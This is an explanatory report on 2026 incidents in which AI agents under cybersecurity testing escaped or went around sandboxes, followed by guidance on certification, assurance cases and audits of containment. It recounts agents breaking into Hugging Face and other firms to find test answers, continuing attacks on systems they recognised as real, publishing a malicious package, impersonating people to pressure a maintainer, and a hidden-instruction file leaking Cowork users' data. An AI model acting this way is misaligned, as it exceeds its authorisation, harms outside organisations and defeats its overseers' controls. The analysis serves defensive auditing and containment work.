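On 9 July two agents independently broke out of their sandboxes and gained administrator rights on the underlying virtual machines. The second tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It then reached the internet through the package service. Breaking out of the sandbox was neither enough to get online nor necessary, since other agents had been online since the day before.

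The agents went looking for ExploitGym's answers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally made public and flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the only customer assets the agents accessed were test answers stored in five datasets. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company's daily records add up to about 17,600 actions.

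Impossible or nearly impossible tasks seem to have contributed. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Anyone writing a threat model for such a test should therefore assume that some agents will keep trying after they run out of permitted ways to succeed.

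### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving the package service's accounts. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. They had used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container, and went on to gain administrator control of a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An attacker might be able to use such credentials to attack the monitoring tool.

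On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its own investigation. OpenAI began containment that day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

Hugging Face stopped the agents about two days after they first got into its production systems. OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access, and it was triggered by their attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its containment failure from Hugging Face.

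OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, described a "highly isolated environment" and a previously unknown flaw in the package service (OpenAI, 2026). It left out the internet access in May and the alert in June, which came out in the August report. Customers should expect a vendor's first incident notice to be similarly incomplete and to change later. Most of the security facts come from OpenAI, although it hired CrowdStrike to check its key findings. METR and Redwood Research published their own review of how the models behaved.

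### Modal's sandbox

The agents attacked Hugging Face partly from a sandbox at Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' code. One of Modal's customers had put an application online that compiled and ran anyone's code without requiring a login. An OpenAI agent gained administrator rights inside that customer's container and used the container to relay traffic.

Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* states that the company's "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The agent's code stayed in the customer's container and affected no other customer. OpenAI's report is consistent with this, so Modal's claim about its platform and isolation appears to be true.

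That boundary protects Modal and its other customers from the code in a sandbox. It did not protect Hugging Face, because the code could still make outside connections. Modal says it never exposes a sandbox to the public by default, and it advises customers who expose one to require a login and restrict outgoing traffic. A login could have kept the agent out of the application, and traffic restrictions could have limited what it did from there, but Modal leaves both to the customer.

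### What OpenAI changed

In the first days OpenAI required everything in this research environment to run in microVMs, denied all outgoing traffic, and blocked access to the package service, which it later removed from the environment. Its longer-term plan, published in August, has four main parts for high-risk code:

- The code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- Two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster around it, limit what the code can contact.
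- The code may not reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a cached service that some work needs. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services that could offer a way around.
- OpenAI's own models will repeatedly test whether these limits hold.

The virtual machines address the container escape of 19 July, but they would not have closed the route that agents used on 8 July. The ban on indirect access does address that route. A second network layer helps only if it blocks something the first allows. If both layers permit the same package service, an agent that can misuse the service gets past both. The cached internet service is therefore worth auditing, because it is the remaining intermediary.

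The case for repeated testing has since grown stronger. By October, OpenAI's models had found new ways to reach the internet when the company directed them to attack its training environment.

OpenAI also changed its monitoring. It already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, an advantage they would not have against a new kind of attack.

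Staff also have to act on alerts. OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June but let the run continue. The new rules for responding to alerts may matter more than a better detector. Responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Internet access left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations. The earliest was in April. All six involved test environments run by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra.

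The models had to find hidden data on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic attributes this to a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The most serious case involved four runs in which the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after its written reasoning identified the system as real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

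Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Other laboratories had used the same evaluator. Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In a letter to Meta on 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned Meta's sandboxing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*,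 2026).

Counting these as four independent failures would be a mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* treats all the later disclosures as the same underlying issue that Anthropic reported, and traces it to a single test scenario. Anthropic describes three scenarios, so the single-scenario explanation looks too narrow. But the two companies agree that the common cause was internet access that should not have been available.

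It is less clear who was supposed to prevent it. A source told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled access to the internet, because real attackers can use it. If the companies had stated in writing that the sandbox blocked all outside connections in a named configuration, they would probably have discovered the disagreement. Someone could also have disproved that claim with one harmless connection attempt before the test began.

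Watching the models would have been a poor substitute for checking whether the route was closed. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's six runs are about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. These figures measure how often a model found the open route and attacked someone through it. The route was open in other runs too, so thousands of uneventful runs did not show that it was closed.

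Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it now asks outside evaluators to block internet access by default, verify the block before every evaluation, and confirm that each task is solvable. Evaluators should also have the model under test try to escape under human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should tell the model that internet access is forbidden, not that it is unavailable, because a model that has been told it is offline may mistake a real website for part of the simulation.

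Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment as they happen. The company searched recent tests in its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking the boundary. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to outside systems being compromised. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access and isolation.

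### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK's AISI had a similar incident in July, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions directed at real people and organizations. In the worst of these, one agent submitted harmful code to an open-source project and then posed as several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance prevented harm and there was no reliable technical barrier to back it up.

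Nine of the 10 runs used Claude Mythos 5 and one used GPT-5.6 Sol, so about 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions. That is much higher than the rate in Irregular's tests, but the two are hard to compare. AISI's runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also gave the agent reason to think that no permitted solution existed.

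No agent broke out of AISI's virtual machines or attacked the institute's other systems. A claim that the sandbox protected those systems would still have been true after the incident, but a claim that agents could not harm outsiders would have been false from the moment AISI turned on open internet access.

The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitors that can block an action during a test. It also requires a justification each time someone grants internet access, which had been the default for this kind of test.

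### An approved address in Cowork

Among these cases, the leak from Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, is the closest to what an ordinary customer might face. An outside researcher showed that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's key could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which was an approved address. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

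Anthropic's fix was a proxy that rejects any key except the session's own. The company put it inside Cowork's virtual machine because its servers could not tell Cowork's requests from any other program's.

Anthropic's own proxy failed while gVisor and the hypervisor held, so Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself. The evidence is consistent with that, although the proxy made the checks it was designed to make, so the mistake was in the design.

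OpenAI's experience fits this lesson only in part. Its package service was an established commercial product, and the Linux kernel, which is older and far more closely examined, failed as well. Cowork's proxy and OpenAI's package service both passed an agent's requests to the outside world. An auditor with limited time should start with components that do this, whoever wrote them.

### Classifying the failures

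The table sorts the cases by whether the agent broke the boundary, went around it, or did harm with access it had been given.

| Case | Control relied on | Kind of failure | How someone noticed | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | Network rules | Went around, by exploiting a permitted service | Staff saw it in May; the July investigation established its extent | No indirect internet access for high-risk code |
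| OpenAI's research cluster | Container | Broke the boundary | Security alert | Virtual machine sandboxes |
| Irregular's tests | Configuration of the test environment | Went around, by an open route | Anthropic's search of old records | Checks before every test |
| AISI's test | Models' own restraint | Permitted harm | General security monitoring | Finer network controls, live monitoring |
| Cowork | List of approved addresses | Permitted harm | Outside researcher | Proxy that checks the key |
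| Application at Modal | The customer's own settings | Permitted harm | Hugging Face's and OpenAI's investigations | Advice to require a login and limit traffic |

The first row could reasonably be labeled a break instead. The network rules worked as written, and the agents went around them by exploiting a flaw in the package service. If OpenAI had counted that service as part of its boundary, the agents would have broken the boundary. The label matters because it suggests a remedy. In early July OpenAI treated the problem as a break and blocked the flaws it knew about, but the service still had internet access, and agents then found another flaw in it.

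Irregular told Reuters that the Meta incident did not involve a "sandbox escape", which is also debatable. The claim is fair if an escape means defeating a barrier, because this route had none. But a customer who had been promised a sealed environment would not have received one.

Only one of the six rows is a plain break of the boundary, and better isolation between the agent and its host would have done little about the others. Six cases are too few to estimate proportions, and they are not independent because three come from the OpenAI incident.

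### Cases missing from the record

An incident enters the public record only if someone notices it and decides to disclose it. Irregular's open route went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic found it only because OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look. The victims that Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins themselves. Other agents have therefore probably done similar things without anyone finding out, especially at companies that do not keep full records of what their agents do.

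Vendors do not always disclose the containment failures they know about. Google knew about its three incidents in July but did not disclose them until The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Willison (2026). Google's reason was that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real. This reasoning helps to decide how urgent an incident is, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to tell customers, because the containment had failed just as badly as in the cases where the model kept going.

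The criteria also change over time. On 16 September OpenAI published six more reports of misbehaviour and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The six included fabricated data and attempts to hide mistakes (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*), but neither is a containment failure by itself. A laboratory that reports more cases than its rivals may have a lower threshold for reporting.

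Most of the known cases also come from tests whose conditions made incidents more likely than they would be in customers' products. The testers had told the models to attack something, removed the usual filters, sometimes set impossible tasks, and repeated the tests thousands of times. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened at Irregular. The frequency of incidents in these tests is therefore weak evidence of the risk from an office assistant.

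But customers have their own disadvantages. Outsiders may plant instructions for an office assistant, as the researcher did with Cowork. Few companies have a security team like OpenAI's, and many run package services that can reach the internet. Such a route can exist in any network, although the tests make an agent more likely to look for one.

A vendor that reports no incidents should be able to explain how it would have noticed one. It can test its detection by having an agent make a harmless but forbidden connection without warning the people on duty, then recording how long they take to respond.

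## Certification and assurance cases

Few buyers have time to collect and assess a vendor's test results, vulnerability record and proofs. With a certificate, they can rely on a laboratory or auditor that has checked a product or company against a published standard. In an assurance case, the vendor argues that a system has a stated property, supports each step with evidence, and invites others to look for flaws.

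### Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products, and one of its requirements directly addresses non-bypassability. A vendor first writes a security target. According to atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), this document identifies the product, which ISO/IEC (2022) calls the target of evaluation. It also lists the threats, the assumptions, and the security objectives that the product's environment must meet. A laboratory then evaluates the product against the security target, and a certification body issues the certificate.

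Non-bypassability falls under ADV_ARC, the requirement on a product's security architecture. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC) for smart cards, and similar devices* (2021) explains how to apply it. A product is non-bypassable if its security functions are "always invoked and cannot be circumvented". The vendor must also show that these functions resist tampering, that untrusted programs stay in separate areas, and that the product starts up securely. Being always invoked and resisting tampering are two of Anderson's three requirements from 1972.

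Testing cannot show that no bypass exists, so the vendor has to argue from the design. For a smart card, the vendor lists the interfaces and explains why each one either does not interact with the security functions or offers no way around them. At start-up, no function may be available before the component that protects it is running. An agent on Kubernetes that starts before the network plugin has processed a new policy would break that rule. Under the smart card guidance, side channels are also a form of bypass.

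Under Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluator checks this description as a separate activity and carries out an independent vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN). The five AVA_VAN levels set how capable an attacker the product must resist: "Basic" at levels 1 and 2, "Enhanced-Basic" at level 3, "Moderate" at level 4 and "High" at level 5. Evaluators rate each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs.

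FMV, a Swedish government agency that certifies products under the scheme, says that an analysis at level 2 would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. The evaluator has to report remaining weaknesses that need Enhanced-Basic potential, but the product can still pass. A product with a level 2 certificate can therefore have a known weakness that a slightly better attacker could exploit.

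AI models can lower an attack's rating without any change in the product, by reducing the time and expertise the attack needs. A vendor that claims to contain a highly capable agent should aim for level 5, which the smart card guidance expects, or explain why a lower level is enough. Level 5 is realistic for a smart card but would be far harder to reach for a sandbox that depends on the whole Linux kernel.

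### What a certificate leaves out

Suppose the vendor of the sales agent's sandbox has a Common Criteria certificate. The table shows how the certificate could be valid but provide little evidence about the retailer's system.

| Part of the certificate | What the laboratory evaluated | What the retailer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The sandbox runtime | The runtime plus a network plugin, a gateway and a package service |
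| Environment | A network on which administrators have closed all other routes | A network that nobody has checked for other routes |
| Version | Build 2.1 | Build 2.3, with two security fixes |
| Configuration | Optional devices turned off | One optional device turned on |

The last row resembles the Firecracker vulnerability of April 2026, which affected only customers who had turned on an optional feature. A certificate for the default configuration would have stayed accurate while those customers were exposed.

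A customer who installs a security update is no longer running the evaluated version. Installing it is still nearly always better than keeping a known vulnerability, so a buyer should also check whether the evaluation included ALC_FLR, an optional requirement that covers how the vendor handles reported flaws.

Under the smart card guidance, the developer of software that runs on an already certified platform has to list the platform security services the software depends on. Agent vendors could usefully do the same for their sandbox, host kernel and network plugin, even without seeking a certificate. They should also name the edition of the standard, since CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-3* (2026) replaced the European text of the assurance requirements in May.

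### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

Cloud vendors more often advertise a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing security, in which it assesses its risks, chooses controls, assigns responsibility for them and reviews the results.

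An auditor might select 25 changes to the gateway's rules and check that someone with the right authority approved each one. This is useful evidence, because an unauthorized change could open a route out. But a rule that lets agents use an internet-connected package service would pass if an authorized engineer had approved it. Neither scheme requires the auditor to list every route out of a sandbox or try to escape from it, so neither can establish that a boundary holds.

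The vendor also chooses the scope, and may have left out the agent product or a supplier that hosts the sandbox. A SOC 2 report normally lists the controls that customers have to operate themselves, and this list is often the most useful part for a buyer. If it includes closing other network routes, the vendor has not claimed to close them.

### How an assurance case works

Assurance cases grew out of safety engineering, where they are called safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces them to British industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Kelly (2003) describes how European regulators moved from checking compliance with detailed rules to asking developers to argue that their systems were acceptably safe.

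The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 requires an assurance case to contain at least a top claim, the argument and evidence for it, and the assumptions behind them. It does not prescribe a notation or set requirements for the quality of the argument, so a badly reasoned case can conform to it.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw the argument as a diagram. Hawkins illustrates it with an insulin pump. The top goal is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and attached notes specify the pump and define "adequately safe" and "routine use". The developer then states a strategy for supporting the goal, which here is to deal with every hazard on a list. Each hazard, such as dangerously low blood sugar, becomes a goal of its own. The developer keeps dividing goals until each one rests directly on evidence.

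Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) works in much the same way. An argument connects a claim to its support and explains why the support is enough. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, describes how the consultancy Adelard uses CAE.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby set a stricter standard. As far as possible, each claim should follow with certainty from the claims below it, so that the uncertainty is visible in the evidence and assumptions. Developers should also search systematically for defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine a step if true, and finish only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

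*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. Take the claim that an agent cannot reach the internet, supported by a failed connection test:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log showing that the agent did reach an outside server.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. For instance, the tester may have used a laptop when the agent runs on a cluster.
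- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The test may be sound but cover only shell commands, when the agent also has a web-fetching tool.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how much it could weaken the argument. These records matter most when someone dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer can then check why. The paper also warns about defeaters that merely inflate confidence. For example, a vendor could list 20 trivial defeaters, answer them all and leave out the package service.

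### Safety cases for AI

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed building safety cases for advanced AI from four kinds of argument: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Containment belongs mainly to the second kind. The UK's AISI made safety cases a research area the same year, and has used these kinds of argument in safety case templates covering cyberattacks and control.

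In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize this work for concentrating on whether a finished system is safe to deploy. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues say that in the AI cases, a system is instead considered safe because its developer could not find problems with it. They also object that one template puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument to connect them.

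This criticism applies well to containment. A vendor that attacked its finished sandbox and found no way out has some evidence that the sandbox is secure. If the vendor also removed the package service's internet connection during design, it can explain why one escape route does not exist.

The most thorough public review of an AI safety case is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because this would require both stealth and awareness of its situation, and the model did not have enough of both.

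The six reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm, described the system's boundaries or stated how long the case would remain valid. They also found counterexamples to the idea that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 a mistaken software release sent errant orders for 45 minutes and cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, because the damage came through privileged access and weak ordinary checks.

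The reviewers credited DeepMind with publishing a case clear enough to criticize, but could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or only for research. They found serious gaps with little help from DeepMind, which suggests that outside review is worth doing even with limited access.

Customers usually have less information than those reviewers did. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) builds a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. It concludes that such a company would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the model itself, but that leading AI developers do not give customers one.

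### A case for the sales agent

The retailer's sales agent is simple enough that a complete assurance case for it can be outlined here. In configuration C, the agent's code runs in a gVisor sandbox on Kubernetes. A network policy sends outgoing traffic to a proxy on another machine, which allows connections only to a package mirror, the gateway and the model provider. C also specifies the build and settings of every component.

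The top claim is:

> Until 31 March 2027, hostile code in the sales agent's sandbox cannot send data outside the three approved services in configuration C.

The case assumes that administrators are honest, that nobody uses side channels, and that the staff who read the sales report do not pass it on. Under these assumptions, data could reach an outsider in four ways, and the case needs one subclaim to rule out each. The data could bypass the proxy, pass through it to an unapproved address, leave through an approved service, or get out after the agent has broken or changed a control.

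| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. All data leaving the sandbox passes through the proxy | A list of routes compared with live traffic; a proof about paths in the network model; connection tests with the policy on and off |
| 2. The proxy forwards data only to the three services | A comparison of the live settings with C; harmless test connections to an unlisted server that the retailer owns |
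| 3. The three services do not pass the agent's data to outsiders | Each service's own network rules; tests that use a second account; the suppliers' written commitments |
| 4. The agent cannot break or change the sandbox, the network policy or the proxy | Red-team reports; escape tests with current models; patch records; a check of what the agent's credentials allow |

If all four subclaims are true, the top claim follows. The next table lists some of the doubts that a reviewer should raise.

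| Defeater | What it attacks | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes always allows traffic between the sandbox and its host machine, where another program could relay data | Rebuts subclaim 1 | Block that traffic with the host's own firewall, then repeat the test from inside the sandbox |
| The package mirror can contact the internet, and the agent influences what it requests | Rebuts subclaim 3 | Disconnect the mirror and load new packages by hand |
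| An attacker's key could let the agent upload data to the attacker's account at the model provider | Rebuts subclaim 3 | Have the proxy reject every key except the retailer's, then test it with a second account |
| The model in the escape test gave up early | Undermines evidence for subclaim 4 | Read the transcripts and repeat the test with known faults planted in a copy |
| The agent has a tool that runs outside the sandbox | Undercuts the step from the subclaims to the top claim | Remove the tool, or widen the top claim and the subclaims to cover it |

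The retailer's developers will probably resist disconnecting the mirror, because they want new packages quickly. If it stays connected, the vendor has to show that the agent cannot send data through it. If the vendor can't show this, it should exclude the mirror from the claim, and someone at the retailer should decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Signing the case with the defeater still marked "open" would make the case pointless.

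Subclaim 4 is the weakest, because gVisor or the host's kernel may have undiscovered faults. The vendor could replace it with a report of what a red team tried against the listed builds, and add the seven-day deadline for patching or stopping the agent. The top claim would then have to change too, because the vendor could say only that it knows of no way to send data out.

### When two layers fail together

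Vendors often support a claim like subclaim 4 by counting layers. Suppose each of two layers fails to stop 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.01% of attacks get past both.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both layers. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The shared causes defeat both layers in 0.1% of attacks, and each layer also fails separately in 0.9%:

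> Shared cause: 10% × 1% = 0.1%
> Two separate failures at once: 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.008%
> Total: about 0.11%

Suppose a vendor calculates that two containment layers, each of which fails 1% of the time, will fail together only 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from causes that disable both, the combined failure rate is about 0.1%, ten times the vendor's figure. Adding a third layer hardly helps if the same causes disable it too, because the rate stays at about 0.1%. Reducing the shared portion from a tenth of failures to a hundredth lowers the rate for two layers to about 0.02%. It is therefore often better to make two existing layers more independent than to add a third.

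Shared causes in the earlier examples include the kernel beneath CrowdStrike's ward and its containers, and any unsafe service that both of OpenAI's network layers allow. In configuration C, one administrator account might be able to edit both the network policy and the proxy's rules. An auditor should ask which kernel, credentials, staff and outside services each pair of layers shares. People can also be a shared cause, as when the same engineer writes both lists of approved addresses and forgets the same service in each.

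Accidents hit shared causes some of the time, but an attacker can look for one and use it in every attempt. The 0.11% figure would then be far too low.

Separate pieces of evidence can also fail from a common cause. DeepMind's reviewers thought its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. For the sales agent, a connection test and a network proof might both start from the same list of routes, so neither would cover a route missing from that list.

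The percentages here are illustrative, and vendors rarely have good enough data to calculate real ones. NASA (2016) found that proposed methods for quantifying confidence in an assurance argument could produce implausible results. The calculation is still useful for comparing designs, but a vendor that advertises a 0.01% failure rate should have to show why the layers are independent.

### The Nimrod safety case

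On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

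The people who prepared the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. According to the Nimrod Review's executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, but gave the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

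Safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, because their writers usually set out to show that a system is safe. This was the engineer Nancy Leveson's first objection when she summarized her paper against safety cases, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, added that reviewers have the same bias and that most published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that other researchers had found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias.

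Containment vendors are similarly tempted to stop looking for defeaters. A sandbox with no known escapes already looks safe, and its vendor has strong commercial reasons not to keep searching.

Leveson also objected to the amount of expert labor that reviews require. Every developer can choose its own form of argument, so a regulator needs experts who can judge all of them. In her comparison, Norway had about 100 staff checking 105 offshore oil and gas installations, whereas the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. One round of the DeepMind review took about four person-months. A vendor that updates its gateway every week cannot get such a review for each release.

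### Making the case harder to fool

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) calls them "invaluable" when used properly, and recommends short documents that operators help to write. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" to draw attention to what might go wrong. The Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

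In Hawkins's process, developers draft each level of the argument, look for reasons it might be wrong, and deal with them before continuing. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the developers update it when the system or its use changes. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the objection that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

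Reviewers can also write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. For the sales agent, one person would try to show that data can leave, perhaps beginning with the package mirror, and would have a reason to keep looking after the first connection test failed. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends counter-cases as a check on confirmation bias. DeepMind's reviewers wrote three, including one against its reliance on human oversight.

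Formal independence is not enough, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows. A buyer should ask what the reviewers read, which defeaters they raised themselves, and whether the vendor changed anything in response. If the reviewers raised no new defeaters, the case may be excellent, but more often the buyer should question how hard they tried.

A case also needs expiry conditions. The sales agent's case has an end date, but it should end earlier if someone changes the configuration, gives the agent a new tool or a much more capable model, or discloses a relevant escape. Monitoring has to detect these events quickly. In their case for the robotics company, Barrett and colleagues had to consider the delay between detection and response, and faulty code that had already reached customers. Leaked data poses the same problem, because withdrawing the case does not recover it.

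These measures address much of the criticism about bias, but they don't provide the evidence Leveson requested that safety cases work better than fixed rules. She pointed out that civil aviation has an excellent record under prescriptive regulation. Andrew Rae, who is more sympathetic to safety cases, agreed in his reply that nobody should make sweeping claims without such evidence, and suggested experiments to test which errors reviewers catch.

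Containment can be assessed using both fixed rules and an assurance case. A fixed rule can require checks that take little effort and apply to almost every deployment, such as testing a forbidden connection before the agent starts. The assurance case can then focus on questions specific to the deployment, such as whether a retailer's package mirror can relay data.

An AI model can now write a long and plausible assurance case that nobody at the vendor understands. Barrett and colleagues propose that the person approving a deployment should write a short statement of what they do and do not understand, and should be able to explain the argument, predict how the system will behave and challenge the case. Someone who had not read the case, like QinetiQ's representatives, would struggle to do this. The researchers have designed tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them.

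## What auditors and regulators can demand to see

A reviewer who doubts a step in a vendor's assurance case usually needs evidence that the vendor holds. A buyer can ask for that evidence or write a right of access into the contract. A regulator may be able to compel the vendor to provide it, depending on which law applies and which companies it covers.

### What an assessor needs

Suppose the retailer hires an assessor to check whether hostile code in the sales agent's sandbox can send data anywhere other than the three approved services. The assessor would need evidence from several companies.

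| Evidence | What the assessor can check with it | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact configuration and builds | Whether the system under review is the one the retailer runs | The retailer, the cloud provider and the vendor each hold part |
| Architecture, including supporting services | Whether any route avoids the proxy or leads out through an approved service | The retailer and its suppliers |
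| Source code or binaries | How the controls behave in cases that no test reached | The vendor |
| Logs | What the agent contacted, and what it tried to contact | Whoever runs the proxy and the gateway |
| Past findings | Whether old faults stayed fixed, and what the vendor rejected as out of scope | The vendor |
| A test environment that matches production | Whether an attack works, without endangering real data | The vendor or the cloud provider |

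Source code is useful only if the assessor can confirm that the running program came from it. A vendor can help by making its builds reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same code gets an identical file. Without the code, the assessor can study the compiled binaries, but this is harder and many software licences forbid it. Logs are most reliable when a component outside the sandbox records them, because an agent that controls the sandbox may be able to alter records kept inside it.

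The assessor also needs to be free to publish its findings. Suppose a sandbox has a flaw that a typical review misses half the time. A vendor that commissions four independent reviews has a 94% chance of getting at least one clean report. If it can suppress the reports that found the flaw, buyers will see only the clean ones. A vendor should therefore say how many reviews it commissioned, and the assessor should secure the right to publish before starting work.

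Most private buyers can demand only what their contracts allow. But in the European Union, financial firms' contracts for technology that supports critical functions must let the firms and their supervisors inspect and audit the supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act has required this since January 2025. The retailer could ask for the same clause, but a large cloud provider has little reason to grant it to a small customer.

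### Six days at OpenAI

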